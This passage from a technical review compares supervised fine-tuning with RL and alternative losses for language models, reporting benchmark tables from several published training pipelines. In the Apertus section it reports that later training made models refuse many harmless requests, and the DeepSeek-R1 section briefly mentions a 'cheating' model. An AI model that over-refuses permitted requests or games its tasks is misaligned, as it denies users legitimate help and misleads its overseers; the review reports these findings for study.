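| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

In a separate programming experiment, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval test from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

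These comparisons changed only the loss, so the loss was part of the problem. The data probably were too, because the mathematics solutions came from NuminaMath. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on that collection lowered every score, while training on better demonstrations with the ordinary loss produced large gains.

DFT also changes what a perfect learner does. Take the company whose demonstrations are 70% formal and 30% casual, and treat each style as one token. If the model is formal with probability q, DFT's average push towards formality is

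0.7 × q(1 − q) − 0.3 × q(1 − q) = 0.4 × q(1 − q)

This is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so training continues until the model is always formal, whereas SFT would stop at 70%. DFT therefore concentrates probability on the most common choice. A developer can do much the same when generating text, for example by lowering the temperature. Wu and colleagues sampled their mathematics answers at temperature 1.0, without this adjustment, so an ordinary SFT model might close part of the gap if it favoured more likely tokens.

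The derivation weights by the probability of the *whole answer*, but that version scored 15.8% on the smaller Qwen model, no better than before training. Whole-answer probabilities are tiny. Even a 100-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.00003. The token-by-token version works, but its success only indirectly supports the argument that led to it.

### When the model knows too little

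DFT lowered the score on Natural Questions, the test of facts found in Wikipedia, from 31.2% to 30.1%, whereas SFT raised it to 36.6%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what a model already predicts, which doesn't help it learn new facts.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* tests this explanation more widely, with a loss that has essentially the same effect as DFT. It maximises each token's probability instead of the logarithm. Before training, the researchers measured the average probability that models gave to the demonstrated tokens, as a rough guide to how much they already knew. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

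| Task | Average token probability before training | Score after SFT | Score with the DFT-like loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medical questions | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles with words drawn in text characters | about 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.0% |

On the puzzles, the difference was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 35.2% after SFT and none after training with the DFT-like loss. At a probability of 0.01, the DFT-like loss has a gradient one hundredth the size of SFT's, so a model that assigns very low probability to the demonstrations hardly learns from them.

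The three tasks differ in more than familiarity, but experiments that varied only model size support the same conclusion. In mathematics, the advantage of the DFT-like loss grew as Qwen2.5 model size increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters. In general instruction training, the smallest model did better with SFT and the largest with the DFT-like loss.

The researchers also tried the ordinary SFT loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. On mathematics this worked about as well as the DFT-like loss, and it scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (38.2% against 36.5%). Most of the harm from ordinary SFT therefore came from the least likely tokens. Some of these may have been errors and others correct steps in unfamiliar wording, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

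DFT could make it harder to train the museum's lamplighter. If the model seldom stops after three sentences, the stop marker is an unlikely token there, and DFT would give it very little weight. A loss that helps a capable model ignore noise could therefore also keep it from learning a new rule.

### A limit on the speed of change

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, change the loss in another way. They borrow from PPO, the RL method that limits each update. Training keeps a recent copy of the model and compares each demonstrated token's probability now with its probability under that copy:

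r = P_now(token) / P_copy(token)

Once r exceeds 1.28, the loss stops pushing the token's probability up until training refreshes the copy. A token with probability 0.01 pauses at about 0.0128 and would need about 16 rounds to reach 0.5. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Proximal SFT thus slows the largest relative changes in probability but does not prevent them.

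Zhu and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on mathematics solutions with long chains of thought. They measured mathematics on six tests and instruction following on IFEval:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 73.9% | 20.1% | 78.1% |
| SFT | 48.0% | 54.4% | 36.8% | 33.5% |
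| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1% | 55.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0% | 73.0% | 35.9% | 69.8% |
| SFT, then proximal SFT | 48.2% | 55.1% | 38.4% | 33.1% |

Proximal SFT kept nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions and most of Llama's, with mathematics scores about one point lower. In the last row, a first phase of ordinary SFT removed the benefit, and a later phase of proximal SFT didn't restore it.

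Shorter answers may explain part of the preserved ability. Zhu and colleagues cut off IFEval answers at 4,096 tokens but trained on solutions of up to 8,192 tokens. Ren and colleagues had found that training on long solutions could make answers to IFEval prompts enormously long. If proximal SFT kept these answers short, more of them would have finished before the cut-off.

### The same loss on the model's own answers

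Wu and colleagues also varied the source of the data. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer the training questions four times each and kept about 140,000 correct answers. Together with their main experiment, this gives a comparison of both ingredients:

| Loss | NuminaMath solutions | The model's own correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| DFT | 31.6% | 35.4% |

Changing the loss added 11 to 14 points, and changing the source added 4 to 6. Making both changes worked best, so their benefits were partly separate. RL with GRPO scored 32.0%, so training on a fixed set of answers was competitive with RL here. The comparison of sources is somewhat confounded, because the dataset of the model's own answers was also larger and included several solutions to some problems.

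DFT's gain on the model's own answers also shows that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on unfamiliar demonstrations. That fits the idea that part of the gain comes from concentrating probability on likely tokens.

### How on-policy distillation works

Filtering the model's own answers requires a way to tell which are correct. On-policy distillation uses a teacher instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice rarely faces. In the on-policy version, the novice plays and the teacher grades every move:

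1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It doesn't write an answer of its own.
3. Each token gets a score, log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

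In the seven times eight example, the student gives "forty" a probability of 0.3 as the first word and the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student opens with "forty", the score is therefore log(0.01/0.3), or −3.4. If it opens with "fifty", which has a probability of 0.5 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher, the score is +0.64. "Fifty" can get a positive score even if a later "four" gets a negative one, whereas GRPO can't score words in the same answer differently.

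At each position, the teacher can score either the one token the student generated or several likely tokens. LMSYS (2026) describes software that supports both versions and can add a reward for completing the task. The single-token version takes less compute but can be brittle on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures.

The score, averaged over the student's answers, equals −KL(student ‖ teacher), so training minimises reverse KL, whereas SFT minimises forward KL. On-policy distillation therefore changes both the source of the text and the loss, and the change of loss has its own effects. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL reduces the variety of a student's answers and gives an unstable signal where the teacher is uncertain. They add forward KL to counter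 this.

For this reason, we can't attribute on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT on prompts with many constraints to the data source alone. We also can't attribute OSPD's success in long conversations to the data source alone, because OSPD used a mixture of both KL directions.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separate the source of the answers from the use of a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods:

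| | No penalty for wrong answers | Penalty for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from outside | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| The model's own fresh answers | SFT on correct answers only | RL (GRPO) |

To measure forgetting, they tested the model on unrelated skills, including programming, common sense and instruction following. At the same accuracy on science questions, the model retained more of these skills when trained with either method in the bottom row. Adding a penalty made little difference. The source of the answers therefore affected forgetting more than the lack of negative examples in SFT did, at least with this model and task.

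Shenfeld and colleagues link the result to KL(starting model ‖ trained model), measured on prompts from the new task. Models with a larger KL divergence forgot more. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language models, and for 96% in a much simpler experiment with images. In the image experiment, changes in the weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well. This may be why Huan and colleagues' activation measure was of so little use for identifying which abilities their SFT model had lost.

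To test whether distance causes forgetting or is only correlated with it, the researchers chose SFT data for the image experiment that would keep the distance small. A small network had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same kind. For a picture of a 4, "4", "8" and "0" were all correct.

Suppose the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.2 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The closest fully correct distribution drops the odd digits and rescales the rest, to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". Khalifa and colleagues proposed the same kind of target for hard constraints. Demonstrations that labelled every even digit "0" would be equally correct but require a much larger change.

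The network forgot less after SFT on the closest labels than after RL, as measured by its ability to recognise pictures of clothing. It forgot more after SFT on labels from an arbitrary correct distribution than after RL. Both SFT runs used the same loss, so the difference in forgetting between them came from the choice of correct answers.

This is the best evidence that imitation doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. But the test used a three-layer network with ten possible outputs, and nobody can calculate the closest correct distribution this way over all possible essays or chat replies. Sampling from the starting model and deleting the wrong answers approximates this distribution, provided the model sometimes answers correctly.

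Trying to keep a model close to its starting point does not always prevent damage. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, SFT with a KL penalty damaged instruction following about as much as ordinary SFT did. The penalty may have been too weak, or it may have restricted changes that would have done little harm.

### Why another model's answers can do harm

Training on another model's answers can damage skills that those answers don't require. In a 2026 study, researchers fine-tuned student models on other models' replies to everyday requests from Alpaca. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some became much worse at mathematics that required long reasoning, and removing mathematics problems from the training data made no difference.

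Qwen students also declined after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so weak teachers can't fully explain the losses. The improbability of the teacher's text under the student model predicted the damage only weakly, and lists of numbers did less harm than chat replies despite being less predictable. Unlikely tokens, the problem that DFT addresses, are therefore probably not the main cause.

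To test whether training had damaged the model as a whole, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own answers and the teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each source. Afterwards, the student was worse at mathematics only under the teacher's label, so it had kept its original ability.

They concluded that the students had adopted the teacher's style of reasoning without being able to reason well in it. Two further tests support this. Starting a solution with a few words from the original student improved the rest, and a little training on the student's old chat replies usually restored most of its mathematics score. This quick recovery suggests that SFT had changed the model's approach to problems more than its ability to solve them.

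Fine-tuning the student on its own answers in the voice of a pirate did little harm to its mathematical ability, though the style differed greatly from its normal one. Unfamiliar wording alone is therefore not enough to cause the damage, which seems to depend on whether the student can still reason in its own way.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Each test used 200 problems, so small differences could be due to chance, and Llama-70B did not recover fully after training that changed all its weights. Still, based on this explanation, developers could try mixing some of the student's own replies into the training data, or having the student rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them.

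### Demonstrations of correcting mistakes

Changing the content of demonstrations doesn't always help. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kang and colleagues varied the proportion of SFT examples that corrected a wrong answer. The trained models corrected only 3% to 5% of their wrong first answers, whatever the proportion.

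The hypothesis is that the loss is the cause. A solution may contain hundreds of tokens, while the decision to accept it or try again takes only a few, so SFT mostly trains the model to write the solution. This is another version of the problem with the lamplighter's stop marker. RL with a reward for the final answer applies the same reward to the solution and the decision.

A competing explanation is that demonstrations usually correct mistakes the student would not have made. But SFT can teach at least some self-correction. After eight passes over long solutions, Ren and colleagues' model learned from ordinary SFT to find and fix a mistake of its own.

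### Losing variety

A model that writes the same good story every time may be less useful than one that can write ten different ones. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) had six models write several answers to each of many prompts, before and after SFT on Alpaca. They used Self-BLEU to measure overlap in wording between the answers (a lower score means more variety) and a language model to rate quality from 0 to 5.

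SFT increased overlap on short writing prompts for all six models and on stories for five. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose earlier training still affected how it answered. The results for Mistral-12B include three alternative losses:

| Training loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
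| SFT | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU (combines focal loss and GEM) | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Focal loss does the opposite of DFT. It multiplies each token's SFT loss by (1 − P)^γ, where P is the probability the model gives the token, so confident predictions get less weight. With γ set to 1, the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of about 0.02 when P is 0.9 and 1.03 when P is 0.01. Unusual wording in the demonstrations therefore has more influence.

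GEM applies the SFT loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the model can fit the data without becoming as confident. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's ideal solution is the SFT solution with flatter probabilities. They expect real training not to reach this solution, but part of GEM's benefit may still resemble that of sampling from an SFT model at a higher temperature.

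These experiments show that the loss affects how much variety survives SFT, but they can't tell us how much should. A base model's answers may vary partly because some miss the point, and quality rose after SFT. Alpaca also has only one answer per request, so we can learn little from it about how many other answers would be equally good.

The effect in mathematics depends on how many attempts the model gets. Replacing SFT with TOFU raised the share of GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered its average success per attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. A developer who wants one reliable answer has reason to prefer SFT or DFT. More varied answers may justify the lower average before RL, which can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one, but Klypa and Cherednichenko did not test this.

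### Which changes identify a cause

DFT improved mathematics results on the same demonstrations, and proximal SFT preserved instruction following. These results are the clearest evidence against the ordinary loss. The clearest evidence about the data source is that SFT on a model's own correct answers behaved like RL on forgetting, without needing a penalty. Both remedies depend on what the base model already knows. DFT can do little when the model gives every demonstrated token a low probability, and filtering leaves no training data when every sampled answer is wrong.

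On-policy distillation is the main case in which the cause of a gain remains unclear, because it changes both the source of the text and the direction of the KL divergence. To separate these changes, an experiment could minimise forward KL on the student's answers in one run and reverse KL on the teacher's answers in another, then compare both with SFT and standard on-policy distillation. All four runs would need the same number of updates to rule out extra training as the cause. It is similarly unclear whether better answers or a more familiar style made the difference in the data mixtures of Hou and colleagues.

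## What developers' stage-by-stage results show

Most experiments that isolated the effect of the loss or the source of the answers used small models and narrow training sets. Some developers publish scores after each training stage, which show how much SFT contributes to a complete model's performance.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that many developers have since followed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then used that model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

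People who compared the answers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and preferred the RL model to both. They preferred the largest RL model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an RL model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

Toxicity, by contrast, fell only modestly, and nearly all of the drop came with SFT. OpenAI reported an average RealToxicityPrompts score of 0.233 for GPT-3, 0.199 after SFT and 0.196 after RL. The people who ranked answers for training were told to put helpfulness first, so RL did little to reward further reductions in toxicity. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, even though users much preferred it.

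RL also undid part of one improvement from SFT. In tasks where the answer should rely only on a given text, such as summarisation, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time, the SFT model 8% and the RL model 17%.

### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published a fuller table for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards:

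| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (familiar constraints) | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2% | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |

After SFT, DPO produced the largest gains in constraint adherence and mathematics. RL, which rewarded these same skills, added only one to three points. But RL came last, when there was less left to gain, so the table doesn't show which method is more effective.

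Safety was highest right after SFT. The average failure rate then rose from 6.9% to 14.5%. A later stage that explicitly penalises rejected answers can therefore make a model less safe if its preference data is mainly about something other than safety.

### Apertus 1.5

The most recent open report with such a table is *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), from a group of Swiss public institutions. It describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both of which went through SFT, RL with verifiable rewards and DPO. The smaller model had a fourth stage, in which a judge model commented on its answers using a published charter of values. The smaller model then learned to give the tokens in its answers the probabilities they would have if those comments were in the prompt.

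| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: + RL | 8B: + DPO | 8B: + charter | 70B: SFT | 70B: + RL | 70B: + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 62.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen (hateful statements) | 53.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
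| Average of 37 tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |

All scores are percentages, and higher is better. SFT alone brought both models above 80% on IFEval, and later training removed about half of the smaller model's remaining failures. The SFT data included answers that programs had checked against the given constraints, so the SFT scores are a good result for training on suitable demonstrations.

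The models are still weak at following new kinds of constraint. In a separate evaluation without a chain of thought, the finished 70B model scored 87.8% on IFEval but only 25.7% on IFBench. The 8B model scored higher on IFBench, at 35.3%.

Xu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which they applied different methods to the same 8B model right after SFT:

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF (several turns and languages) |
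|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| DPO on the model's own fresh answers | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 85.8% | 83.0% |

Online DPO did about as well as RL on IFEval, although its judge rated answers for helpfulness and no program checked whether they met the constraints. DPO on fixed pairs of answers, written by 24 other models, left the IFEval score unchanged. Both kinds of DPO penalise rejected answers, so the penalty alone can't explain online DPO's gain. The source of the answers probably mattered, as it did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment on forgetting, but the two kinds of DPO also used different judges.

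Some of the later gains may come from better use of knowledge the model already had. DPO raised the 70B model's score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 44.4% to 56.9%. Preference training is unlikely to have taught it enough new facts to explain that gain. The model's answers on chat tests also grew from 253 to 495 tokens on average, and a model that writes more before answering can do more reasoning. Its score after SFT may therefore understate what it had learned.

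The results for bias and toxicity are harder to interpret. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that can prompt a stereotyped answer. In common evaluation software, ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell if a statement is hateful. A model can get better at recognising hateful text without writing less of it. The 8B model's ToxiGen score rose by almost 20 points during RL, although the model trained mainly on tasks such as mathematics, programming and following explicit constraints at that stage. One plausible reason is that the model got better at answering short questions with a fixed set of answers.

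### Faults that came from the SFT data

The length of the demonstrations also caused a problem in Apertus. After SFT on examples of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8B model's score on a test of finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts held up. The developers kept the same loss function but added a second round of SFT that included much longer examples.

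They also trained models on the same conversations with and without chains of thought. With reasoning switched on, the models trained on chains of thought scored 7 to 18 points higher in mathematics but 12 to 14 points lower on the instruction-following tests IFEval and Multi-IF. Those scores fell mainly because about a quarter of the chains got stuck in repetition and never reached an answer. This supports the suspicion that unfinished answers cause much of the decline in instruction following in similar experiments.

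In Apertus, preference training reduced the share of faulty outputs of this general kind from 1.7% to 0.6% in the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% in the 70B model. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a similar remedy in the models it builds on, whose developers added a short preference stage to the smaller ones to remove repetition.

### Safety after later training

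The decline in Tülu 3's safety scores has a parallel in Olmo 3, a newer family from the same institute. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested its published 7B checkpoints on two sets of unsafe requests. The "Think" versions write a long chain of thought first, and the "Instruct" versions answer directly. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
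|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the base model in both branches. DPO then raised the unsafe rate, and after RL both branches still had a higher rate than the Instruct model had after SFT. Instruct's rate rose slightly on SORRY-Bench and doubled on AILuminate.

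Preference optimisation doesn't always have this effect. Apertus used preference prompts from Olmo 3's data, but with new answers and a new judge, and its average safety score rose by 3.9 points at 8B and 5.4 at 70B. The comparison with Olmo 3 is rough because the models and tests differ. The later stages also made the Apertus models refuse far more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

### DeepSeek-R1

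In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tried to teach reasoning without any SFT, by training a very large base model directly with RL. They rewarded correct answers and keeping to a set layout. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. RL had needed some SFT first in Chu and colleagues' card game and on He and colleagues' small cheating model, but this base model already succeeded often enough for RL to work without it.

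R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, and the rewards gave it no reason to write clearly. The developers therefore returned to the base model and alternated SFT with RL:

| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| First intermediate version | SFT on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 71.7% |
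| Second intermediate version | RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Third intermediate version | SFT on about 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The first round of SFT produced a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of demonstrations. The second round supports their explanation, because SFT on far more data produced a model that matched R1-Zero in mathematics. About 600,000 of those demonstrations were reasoning examples, which the developers obtained largely by sampling answers from the RL-trained model and keeping the good ones, so SFT's success in teaching mathematics depended partly on RL.

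The developers then used the same 800,000 demonstrations to train smaller models by SFT alone. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 55.5% and a 32-billion-parameter one 72.6%. The 32B base model reached only 47.0% when they applied RL to it directly for more than 10,000 steps. For a developer with access to a strong teacher, SFT was the better choice at this size. The comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher, though, and a longer or better-tuned RL run might have narrowed the gap.

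### A model that reasons well after SFT

Many public datasets now contain answers from reasoning models, so a developer can start from them without training a teacher. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an Amazon project that did this with a 106-billion-parameter base model. The team trained the model on nine million public examples for three passes, some written by DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, and then ran seven stages of RL.

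RL on reasoning did not visibly improve the model's AIME 2025 score, which was 90.8% after SFT and 88.0% after RL. The competition has only 30 problems, so the drop is less than one problem and may well be chance. RL did raise the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 68.2% to 73.5%.

Control improved much more. RL on instruction following raised the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%, and the score on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1% to 55.8%. Two other RL stages came between SFT and this one, so the starting scores don't exactly measure the model's control after SFT alone. The final IFBench score of 76.9% shows that current open models can do well on unfamiliar constraints, even though Apertus scored low.

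Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds a model's abilities and is more than a warm-up for RL. Their mathematics results support this, though several of the models that generated the demonstrations had already undergone RL.

### Reinforcement learning before the format is in place

SFT sometimes serves a more modest purpose. Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes a series of RL runs on one or a few graphics processors. One run trained an agent to answer questions by searching. At first all its search queries were malformed, so every rollout failed the format check in the same way. The reward stayed flat, and RL had nothing to reinforce.

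A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples solved the problem. Some attempts now passed and others failed, so the same reward began to give a useful signal.

But a flat reward doesn't always mean the model needs SFT. In another of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. An early chapter attributes this to a missing round of SFT, but the chapter about the run attributes it to a task that was far too hard, and the remedy was an easier task. In a third case, an arithmetic game, the software cut off every answer at 256 tokens before the model could finish, and raising the limit fixed the run. A developer should therefore read some of the failed answers before choosing a remedy.

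The book is one practitioner's account, without repeated runs or a comparison group for the search agent. It usefully illustrates a mechanism, but controlled experiments provide better evidence for it.

### What else changes between stages

When a model improves in a training stage after SFT, the gain may come from new data. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA removed prompts flagged as potentially unsafe from a collection of real user requests before SFT, but kept them for preference training so that the model could learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. If a model trained this way becomes safer during preference training, part of the reason is that the developer reserved those prompts for that stage.

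Later stages also use more compute. The RL stage for the smaller Apertus model, for example, used about a million rollouts. To measure how much the change of method contributed, a developer would have to continue SFT with the same prompts and a similar amount of compute, then compare the two models.

An error in the training setup can look like an effect of the training method. The Apertus team left the charter stage out of the 70B model because it seemed to harm mathematical performance. After the release, they traced the harm to inconsistent tokenizer settings between two training runs.

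Developers also choose which tests guide their work and which scores to publish. From SFT to the final version, the 8B Apertus model gained 7.7 points on the 37 tests used during development, but only 3.5 on six held-out tests. The 70B model gained 9.0 points on the development tests and 3.2 on the held-out ones. Part of this gap is probably due to differences in the skills tested, since the held-out tests cover neither chat nor instruction following. The stage-by-stage table for Rufus-Air mostly reports the scores that each stage was meant to improve, so losses elsewhere are hard to see. It includes no safety scores.

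The developers of the leading closed models don't publish comparable tables, so outsiders can't tell what SFT contributes to those models. Open developers increasingly release the model from every stage, as the Apertus and Jais 3 teams have done. Outsiders can then run tests that the developer left out. Such tests revealed that unsafe answers rose after Olmo 3's SFT stage.
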